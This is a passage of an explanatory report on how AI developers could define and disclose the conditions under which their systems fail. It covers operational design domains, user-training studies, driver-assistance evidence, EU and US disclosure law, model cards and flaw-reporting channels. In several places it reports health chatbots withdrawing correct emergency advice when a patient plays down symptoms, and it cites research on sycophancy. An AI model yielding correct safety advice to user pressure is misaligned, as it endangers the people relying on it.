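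Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offer another list, including location, data sources, types of user interaction, tasks and technical constraints such as memory. They add that a system should warn the user or decline to answer when an input is unlike its training data. That would help with input in a rare language, but less with the health chatbots that withdrew correct advice, because a patient who says the bleeding is probably nothing is using ordinary words.

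### Deriving the envelope from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a method in January 2026 for deriving one from recorded operations instead. It works as follows:

1. Describe each recorded situation as a list of numbers, such as rainfall, altitude and speed. Mark it as inside or outside the ODD, and merge near-duplicates among the inside samples.
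2. Put the parameters on comparable scales and treat each remaining inside sample as an "anchor point".
3. Around each anchor, place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width depends on how close the neighbouring anchors are.
4. Combine the functions into one score for any new situation x: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …, where α₁ is the value of the first anchor's function at x, and so on.
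5. Choose a threshold using inside samples held back for this purpose, so that the method wrongly excludes only a small, stated share of good situations. A new situation is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.
6. Check every sample known to be outside. If one scores too high, narrow the function that contributes most to its score, and repeat until all outside samples score below a set maximum.

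In a simplified example with only rainfall, the anchors are at 2 and 4 mm per hour, each function has a width of 1 mm per hour, and the threshold is 0.5. Rain of 3 mm per hour scores 0.85 and is inside the envelope, while 7 mm scores 0.01 and is outside. Rain of 5 mm scores 0.61, so the method would include it. If a test shows that 5 mm should be outside, the method narrows the function around 4 mm. Halving its variance (the square of its width) lowers the score at 5 mm to 0.37, and 3 mm remains inside at 0.75.

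The method always produces the same envelope from the same data, regardless of the order of the samples, which matters for certification. The researchers tested it on artificial examples and one real aviation problem. But the envelope can be no better than the labels. If engineers label a situation as inside the envelope because an aircraft flew there, and nobody noticed that the AI system had failed, the envelope will include the failure condition.

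### Language has no agreed list of dimensions

Someone also has to choose the parameters before the method can be used. Engineers have agreed on many of them for cars, including rainfall, light and speed, but no such list exists for text.

Some failure conditions of language models would fit an ODD easily. Software can count tokens and messages, and a clock could have detected the hour-long breaks that triggered the bug in Claude Code. Other conditions require a judgement about meaning, such as whether a message is "colourful" or a patient is playing down symptoms. A second model can judge this, but it will make mistakes. Suppose 2% of messages are colourful, and the second model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 73% of its warnings would be false.

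A deeper problem is that similar texts can get very different results. The German method depends on similar conditions giving similar results: if a car copes with rain of 4 and 6 mm per hour, it will probably cope with 5. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, by contrast, disappeared when the message included normal laboratory results. Developers could turn each message into an embedding and define an envelope over the embeddings, but no user could follow a rule such as "keep dimension 412 below 0.3".

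Cars have this problem too, to a lesser degree. An engineer working through roads, weather and traffic might never think to specify 3-centimetre reflective strips. An ODD for a language model would leave out more, so it would need a longer list of known failures to go with it.

### What an entry for a chatbot could contain

A narrow product is a more realistic place to start than a general model. An entry for a chatbot that advises adults how soon to seek medical care could look like this, with invented figures:

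| Attribute | Inside the envelope | What the software does outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Urgency of a new symptom in an adult | Declines questions about drug doses or children and gives a nurse's number |
| Language | English and Swahili | States which languages it supports |
| Length | Up to 30 user messages or 20,000 tokens | Starts a new conversation and carries over any urgent advice |
| Attachments | None | Asks the user to describe the symptom |
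| Version | Named model, instructions and tools, with a test date | Stays offline until the developer has rerun the tests |

Below it, the developer would list known failures inside the envelope. An entry might read, "When a patient plays down symptoms after being told to go to hospital, the chatbot withdraws the advice in 12 of 60 test conversations, compared with 1 of 60 otherwise. This happens in about 3% of real conversations." The list could form part of the instructions for use that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

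The developer should not simply exclude that failure from the envelope. Describing a chatbot as "not intended for users who understate their symptoms" would exclude many of the people it is supposed to help, and they would be unlikely to realise that the exclusion applied to them.

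## Does telling users about a failure condition change what they do?

People who learn about a failure condition usually get better at recognising it on a test, but experiments have rarely shown that they then make better decisions. Better decisions also depend on whether people notice the condition in time and have anything better to use instead.

### Teaching people where a language model fails

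In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people when to trust an AI system. Their program looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the system too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. Some participants learned these descriptions before they started. Others got advice on each case about whether to use the system's answer, and some got both.

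In one task, participants decided whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with help from GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
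| People with the AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the AI, after teaching | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the AI and advice on each case | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with the AI, teaching and advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Teaching raised accuracy by about 5 points on the traffic lights, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but did not raise it on the exam questions. Advice on each exam question may have lowered accuracy, although that difference could be due to chance. Everyone who worked with the AI also saw a card about its performance, so the experiment compares teaching with a short document rather than with no information.

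In December 2025, Stringham and colleagues investigated the poor result on exam questions. The result might have been poor because GPT-3.5's errors formed no pattern, because the program described the patterns badly, or because joint accuracy was the wrong way to measure teaching.

They found that the errors did form patterns. Every maths subject in the benchmark met their threshold, a conditional failure rate of at least a third. In health, two subjects met it, and they contained 37% of the errors. Stringham and colleagues also examined 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. A GPT-4o user would have less to remember, but remembering that pattern would give no warning of the other 89% of errors.

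The descriptions were a more likely cause of the poor result. Those that Mozannar and colleagues' program wrote for GPT-3.5's exam errors scored only 2.4 to 3.1 out of 5 for how well they matched the known patterns. One, for abstract algebra, was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could cover almost any hard question.

Stringham and colleagues then reused Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions in a study with a different measure. For each of 20 exam questions, 20 participants recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions and judged the same questions again, and 18 of them did better. Chance alone would produce such a large average gain in about one in 1,100 studies (p = 0.0009), and the effect size of 0.88 is large by convention.

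The study has several limitations. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task. No control group judged the questions twice without teaching, so practice could explain part of the gain. GPT-3.5 is also too old to justify applying these particular lessons to a current model.

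The study may also overstate how much better people became at predicting failures. Five of each participant's 20 questions matched none of the descriptions. Participants recognised this 0% of the time before the teaching and 63% afterwards. If all 20 questions counted equally, this change alone would have raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The actual gain was 20 points for participants without graduate-level computer science and 11 for the others, so most of it may have come from learning when no description applied, which is useful but different from spotting a failure condition.

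Accuracy rose on 10 of the 15 groups of questions, stayed the same on one and fell on four. It fell most on moral scenarios, from 64% to 12%, because participants expected the model to fail in 16 of 25 judgements before the teaching and in only 3 afterwards. They had learned that the model does well on sociology, and they seem to have assumed this included moral questions. Similarly, a description about calculations may have misled them about questions on statistics and machine learning. A disclosure can therefore make people worse at predicting failures if it doesn't make clear what the condition covers.

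### When there is no better option

People who know that a tool often fails may still do better with it than without it. On the exam questions, people working alone answered only 53% correctly. If GPT-3.5 got a third of the questions in some subject wrong, that subject would count as a failure pattern, but an average participant who stopped using the model there would probably have done worse. This could explain why teaching people the failure patterns didn't raise joint accuracy, even if they understood what they were taught.

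The traffic-light task offered more room for improvement because people and the AI were about equally accurate overall, so participants could gain by learning which photos to judge for themselves. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because GPT-3.5's explanations often revealed when it was unsure. Two tasks are too few to tell which reason is correct.

Users should compare the tool's failure rate under the condition they face with that of the best alternative they have. Suppose a translation tool gets 5% of ordinary sentences wrong and 40% of sentences with medical terms. A nurse who would get 20% of the medical sentences wrong should translate those without the tool. A nurse who doesn't speak the patient's language has to use the tool or find an interpreter, so a warning would be much more useful if it came with an interpreter's phone number. Stringham and colleagues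 say they don't know how to guide users who recognise that they should not use a model but cannot do the task themselves, and they describe this as an open problem.

### What drivers know and what they do

Drivers can usually take over from the car, but many don't know when they should. In a 2021 study cited in the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), DeGuzman and Donmez found that drivers had limited knowledge of adaptive cruise control even when they owned it.

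*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) tested whether training would help. In the first experiment, 60 people learned what adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and a combined highway system can and cannot do. One group also got feedback on practice questions, and another got extra lessons on distraction and overtrust. Everyone then drove in a simulator and was supposed to switch a system off when it reached one of its limits.

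The training clearly improved knowledge. Scores on adaptive cruise control rose from 62% to 91% in the feedback group and from 70% to 82% in the group with only basic training. Yet all three groups made the right decision in about 70% of the simulated situations. Across the groups, 98% of responses were correct in heavy traffic, but only 48% where lane lines had faded and 43% in a dark tunnel. Drivers who switched off cruise control in the tunnel took 17 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 470 metres.

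Every group received some training, so the experiment can't show how untrained drivers would have done. The simulated systems also never failed, and a few participants said they had left a system on because nothing was visibly wrong. This makes the test more like ordinary driving than an emergency. If a system fails in 2% of tunnels, each successful trip through the others gives the driver another reason to ignore the warning.

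Reading about a system beforehand may do even less. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

Teaching drivers a system's limits may even make them slower to take over from it. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared drivers who learned the system's limits, drivers who learned about their own responsibility to watch the road, and drivers with no training. Those who learned the limits took over more slowly than either of the other groups, perhaps because they spent time checking the situation against what they had learned. When there was no early sign of trouble on the road, drivers trained in their responsibility took fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than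 the other groups did.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, questioned whether it is practical to expect drivers to remember many limits of a driver-assistance system. In their study, two kinds of training led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the system, but the kind that taught its limits also biased people against it.

These results suggest that a general instruction to watch the road works better than a long list of failure conditions. Such an instruction suits driver assistance because the driver is supposed to supervise all the time. "Check every answer" is less practical advice for someone who uses a chatbot precisely because checking would take too long.

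Lessons about language models have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a model in a science task. But the paper also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce students' reliance on wrong advice from ChatGPT. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which a user's mistakes carried over into the model's advice. Training users made the model less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but did not stop their errors from spreading. The researchers concluded that the systems also need to change.

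### How many owners respond to a recall

A vehicle recall repair is free and usually takes one visit to a dealer. Even so, about 61% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The rate was about 80% when a remedy was available within 60 days and about 50% when it took a year. Newer cars were also more likely to be repaired, with a rate of 84% for recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old.

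These figures don't measure how many people ignore a warning they have read. Some recall letters go to old addresses, and some owners get the repair only because a dealer notices the recall during a service. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditor, lists convenience, perceived danger, awareness, availability of parts and the vehicle's age as the main influences on whether owners get the repair. US law does not require individual owners to get a recalled vehicle repaired.

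More effort from manufacturers can raise recall repair rates. After defective Takata airbags killed 27 people in the United States, manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly by letter, phone, email and social media. They described the danger vividly and offered loan cars and repairs at home. Together with other measures, this brought the repair rate to almost 80%. GAO also reports that recalls with remote software updates have very high completion rates, because owners have to do very little.

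A repair rate doesn't measure whether owners avoided the failure condition before the repair. Ford F-150 owners, for example, could have switched off cruise control before passing a shiny lorry, but the number of completed repairs would be the same whether they did or not.

### Warnings during use

A runtime warning means people don't have to remember a failure condition, but they still have to judge whether to follow the system's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this judgment with 400 online participants, who answered difficult logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

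One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words the model was less certain about, and a fourth saw reasoning without a final answer.

For cases where the participant and the model disagreed, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed advice that was better than their own answer by the rate at which they followed advice that was no better. If people follow 60% of the better advice and 40% of the rest, the ratio is 1.5. A warning that halves both rates leaves the ratio at 1.5, even though people make fewer mistakes from trusting the model and lose half the benefit of its good advice.

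The warnings generally reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. Only the simple reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Participants answered 36% of those questions correctly before seeing the advice and 46% afterwards. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. No group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice.

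The reminder appeared on every answer, so this was not a test of a warning shown only in a failure condition. Mozannar and colleagues' case-by-case advice comes closer to that, but it did not clearly help in either of their tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact phrasing.

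### Comparing the four channels

A developer can describe a failure condition in a document, teach users about it, warn them during use, or stop the system from working when the condition occurs. These options differ in what users have to do.

| Channel | What the user must notice | What the user must remember | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document read beforehand | The relevant passage, and later the condition itself | The condition and its limits, possibly for months | Avoid the condition, check the result or use something else |
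| Training | The condition itself | The condition, its limits and the right response | Respond correctly, sometimes within seconds |
| Runtime warning | The alert | Little, if the alert includes instructions | Act on it in the time available |
| Block on use | That the system has stopped or refused | Nothing | Do the task another way, or safely leave it |

A document is most useful to people who can plan ahead, such as an employer scheduling roadside work. Training is better for people who use a system often and have only a few conditions to learn. Neither helps much if the person can't recognise the condition.

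Warnings and blocks work only for conditions the system can recognise, such as a very long conversation. The maker has to disclose other failure conditions in advance, such as a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

A block requires the least attention from users, but it takes the choice away from people with no better option. If a health chatbot were blocked from discussing bleeding because it sometimes gives poor advice on it, a user who could not reach a clinic might get no help. Blocks make most sense when a failure could be severe and the user has a safe alternative, such as a nurse's phone line.

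There is less evidence on blocks than on training. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, a survey for IIHS, some drivers found attention reminders and lockouts annoying and tried to get round them, but most found them helpful and felt safer with them. Those opinions are encouraging, but they don't show how many crashes the lockouts prevented.

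### Too many warnings

People may stop paying attention to warnings that are usually unnecessary, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a chatbot puts a warning on 10% of its answers, and one in 20 of the flagged answers is wrong. Someone who asks 20 questions a day will see about two warnings a day but only one justified warning every ten days, and may have stopped reading the warnings by the time a justified one appears.

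Bo and colleagues expect a permanent disclaimer to lose its effect over time and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. Their experiment could not test this, because each participant answered just four questions. Tesla may have had this loss of effect in mind when it made its poor-visibility alert quieter.

Few users will remember a complete list of 50 failure conditions. Developers could instead give users a short list of the conditions that cause the most harm and that users can do something about, and make the full list available to businesses and regulators.

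### Advertising that contradicts the warning

Marketing can affect how much people trust a system before they reach the warning. In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reported by Automotive Fleet, 90 people drove the same vehicle after a short introduction to its driver assistance system. Half heard that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and got an upbeat description of what it could do. The others heard that it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident and sometimes overconfident. The researchers changed both the name and the introduction, so the result doesn't show how much the name alone mattered.

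In a separate survey of more than 2,000 drivers about system names already on the market, "Autopilot" in particular suggested to people that they could stop watching the road, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that Tesla's manual describes Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but a driver could hear the name every day without reading that page. The public statements NHTSA asked Tesla to justify raise the same concern about FSD.

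Regular users also misunderstand these systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The survey covered 600 active users, according to Carrier Management.

Names alone probably don't explain these differences, since Super Cruise had a higher figure than Autopilot. The researchers think the systems' design also plays a part, and different kinds of drivers may choose different cars. All three systems required drivers to keep watching the road, but hundreds of hours of uneventful driving may have persuaded many drivers that they didn't need to.

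## What must AI developers disclose now, and how can outsiders report failures?

As of December 5, 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law in force that requires AI developers to disclose the conditions under which their systems fail. The EU has passed a rule that comes close, but it covers only "high-risk" systems and does not apply until December 2027. US rules for medical devices already require warnings about some failure conditions, while new state laws on the most powerful models mainly cover catastrophes. Outsiders can report failures, but most reporting forms omit details a developer would need to reproduce the failure.

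### Instructions for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do. Its high-risk category includes AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices and toys. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it at work.

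Providers of high-risk systems will have to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a hiring tool sorts 96% of applications correctly but gets 40% of two-column CVs wrong. If 3% of applicants use that layout, their CVs account for 30% of the tool's errors. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, and "96%" might be enough for that. Under Article 13, the provider would also have to disclose the problem with two-column CVs if it knew about it or could have foreseen it.

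The provider might not have to disclose the 40%, because Article 13 does not mention failure rates for specific circumstances. The provider might write only that "accuracy may vary with document layout". A regulator could object that this is too vague, since the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The article also sets no minimum effect size, so a cautious provider could list 200 circumstances and leave the employer to guess which ones matter.

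The instructions go to the employer. Article 13 gives job applicants no right to see them, even though an applicant could avoid the problem in ten minutes by changing the layout.

A serious weakness on an ordinary CV layout could put the tool in breach of Article 15 even if the instructions describe it perfectly. The article requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Finck (2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

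If a provider discovers a failure condition after release that gives it reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

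Instructions that omit a known failure condition are incomplete, so Article 20 arguably applies even when the provider can't fix the fault. In that case, correcting the instructions and informing deployers might be enough. Article 20 requires action "immediately" but sets no number of days, whereas US carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect.

### The omnibus postponed these duties

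None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start. It moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

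A high-risk system released before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned in April that this could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the law. That is most likely for tools that rarely change. Products built on language models change often, so disputes about them will probably be over whether a particular update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

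Makers of regulated products may also get exemptions. The omnibus allows limits on specific duties, including those in Articles 13, 15 and 20, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which duties and products this covers. The Act itself leaves cars almost entirely to EU vehicle law, so a car that fails to detect pedestrians in reflective strips would not come under Article 13 even in 2028.

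### Reports after serious harm

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

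- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure

Providers can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own incident reporting rules. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model must report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

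Probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet. The omnibus did not postpone the article, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the reporting duty.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early-warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. It could do so if many providers reported similar incidents. But through these reports, authorities would learn of a failure condition only after it had led to serious harm, and Article 73 does not require providers to report how often the condition occurs. European authorities could therefore have the same problem as NHTSA, which knows of nine Tesla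 crashes in poor visibility but has no mileage figures to compare them with.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the omnibus did not change their dates. Developers of models released before then have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

Article 53 requires a developer to give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, and to keep that information up to date. No other rule that now applies to language models in the EU comes closer to a duty to disclose failure conditions. But the Act's list of minimum contents is much less demanding. For example, it includes the maximum input size but not how well the model works on shorter inputs. In *LOCA-bench*, GPT-5.2 got much worse at office tasks with inputs well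 below its maximum size. A developer could state the maximum without mentioning such a decline, and it is debatable whether a business would then have a good understanding of the model's limitations.

A business that thinks a model developer has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission, which describes the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Ordinary chatbot users can't use this channel.

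artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers of the most capable models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that while an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, future incidents may not be.

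Most AI products are neither high-risk systems nor general-purpose models. When the European Commission prepared the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems were expected to face no requirements, according to a Commission Q&A. The one requirement specific to chatbots is to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. The maker of a travel-booking assistant would therefore have to disclose that the assistant is an AI system, but not that it misreads ambiguous dates such as 04/05.

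### The EU's new liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers newly released software, including AI. People can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that the maker was careless. Each EU country implements the directive through its own laws, so the procedure will vary somewhat.

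The directive does not require anyone to publish failure conditions in advance. They can still become known during a lawsuit, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claimant might, for example, seek internal test results showing that a health chatbot withdraws emergency advice under pressure.

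Judges consider instructions and warnings when they decide whether a product was defective. But according to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So a maker has some reason to disclose a failure condition, but can't rely on disclosure to escape liability. It may also worry that a record of the condition will help someone sue. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose AI assistant booked the wrong flight would need another legal basis for a claim.

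### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that diagnoses or treats disease under the same basic rules as other medical devices. The labelling of a prescription device must include the relevant hazards, when clinicians should not use the device and the precautions for safe use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI-enabled devices also describe known limitations, such as too little data on some groups of patients. Guidance is not binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores it when the company seeks authorisation.

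IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is a good example of a system with condition-specific limits. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, it advised against using the device on patients who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It also advised against using it on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. A nurse can check these conditions by asking the patient, so the limits are easy to follow. The FDA did not say in its announcement how often the device would fail in such patients, and some of the limits concern the disease more than the software.

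After release, device makers must also report within 30 days any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. This makes the FDA's rule much better than the EU's Article 73 at catching near misses. The FDA also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

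An individual AI error may not count as a malfunction, though. In the study behind its authorisation, IDx-DR detected 87.4% of cases of more than mild disease. A device with that rate will miss about 126 of every 1,000 affected patients while working as specified. If 60 of those 126 patients had something in common, such as photographs from a badly adjusted camera, nobody would notice unless someone compared the cases.

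When a medical device maker corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. A correction can be a repair, a software update or new labelling, so adding a warning about a newly discovered failure condition can trigger a report even if the software stays the same. The FDA may classify such a correction as a recall, even though no device goes back to the maker.

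These rules apply to products that legally count as medical devices. They may not cover a chatbot that gives general health information if the company offering it does not claim that it diagnoses disease.

### State laws on frontier models

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

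Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents.

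Neither law is meant for ordinary reliability failures. Suppose a chatbot tells a bleeding patient to go to hospital, withdraws the advice when she plays down her symptoms, and she dies. If the chatbot were a medical device in the United States, its developer would have to report the death within 30 days. Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report it, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control in the usual sense.

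### How the laws compare

The table asks of each law whether a developer has to disclose an ordinary reliability failure that occurs in one narrow condition.

| Law | Is disclosure required? | To whom | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Deployers | With the system | Dec 2, 2027 or Aug 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | If the system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and deployers, plus authorities if there is a risk | Immediately | Same dates |
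| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only after a serious incident | National authorities or the AI Office | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Aug 2, 2026, but probably no effect before Dec 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Limitations in general | Businesses building on the model | Before they build on it, with updates | Aug 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Only after a serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay | Aug 2, 2025 |
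| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if a court orders it | The claimant | During a lawsuit | Dec 9, 2026 |
| FDA device rules | Yes, if it matters to safe use | Clinicians, and the FDA after certain events | With the device; 30 days for incidents and 10 working days for corrections | In force |
| California SB 53 | No, unless it leads to a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Jan 1, 2026 |
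| New York RAISE Act | No, unless it leads to a safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours | Jan 1, 2027 |

Only Article 13 and the FDA's labelling rules require a warning to the people operating a system before anyone is harmed. Neither covers a coding assistant or a general chatbot. Anthropic explained that Claude Code had been losing its earlier reasoning after an hour of inactivity, though none of the laws in the table clearly required that disclosure.

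### What model cards and system cards contain

Developers also voluntarily publish model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document about one model, while a system card is longer and usually covers a product's safety tests. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) trace model cards to a 2019 template by Mitchell and colleagues for recording a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

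That template would suit failure conditions well. It has a heading for "factors" that may change performance, including groups of people, the instrument that captured the input, and the environment. One of its examples is low light, which often makes face detection worse. Developers were supposed to report results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors.

System cards for language models tend to report scores by type of harm, such as self-harm or violent content. For example, OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card had no category for long conversations, so readers could not tell from it whether the model broke rules more often in them.

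Some system cards do name conditions under which a model fails. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that background noise, echoes and poor-quality audio seemed to weaken the model's safeguards in voice conversations. A user could recognise all three. But OpenAI described the evidence as anecdotal and gave no failure rate, so a business could not tell whether to block noisy calls or ignore the problem.

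Lucaj and colleagues propose separate templates for documenting the data, the model and the finished application, to match the AI Act's documentation rules. They recommend leaving each version of a document unchanged and writing a new one when the system changes. This would help with failure conditions, because if a developer overwrites the old document, users of an earlier version lose the warnings that still apply to it.

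Separate documents could also put information where people need it. The team that trains a model may know that it struggles with long inputs, while the team that builds a chatbot knows that its conversations rarely exceed ten messages. The application's template refers back to the model's, so a customer can check both.

### Where outsiders can send a report

A flaw report is an outsider's account of how an AI system can behave in an unsafe or unwanted way. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for submitting such reports. Four belong to AI companies (two to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google), and the rest to security agencies, incident databases and similar organisations. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and people who receive reports.

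The shortest form has 7 fields and is OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, a platform that pays people for finding security bugs. The longest has 53 and is for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, which could put off an employee who finds a fault in a tool their own company sells. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations.

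Many reporting forms don't accept ordinary failures. In the comparison, three of the four company forms cover security vulnerabilities and the other covers safety incidents. Longpre and colleagues use the word "hazard" for a flaw that hasn't yet harmed anyone, such as a model misreading dates. Five of the 12 systems accept hazards, but all five belong to databases or other outside organisations, which can't fix the model. Companies do receive ordinary complaints through support pages and feedback buttons, and user complaints helped Anthropic find its faults in 2025 and 2026. Those channels are better suited to reporting a single wrong answer than to reporting a tested claim about when the model fails.

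Even many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems, or which system to use for a particular flaw. People report some flaws on social media instead.

Outsiders can also report failures to a regulator. Patients and doctors can report device problems to the FDA, and drivers can complain to NHTSA. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. No equivalent public office collects reports of failures by chatbots that are neither medical devices nor involved in a catastrophe.

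### Details a developer needs to reproduce the failure

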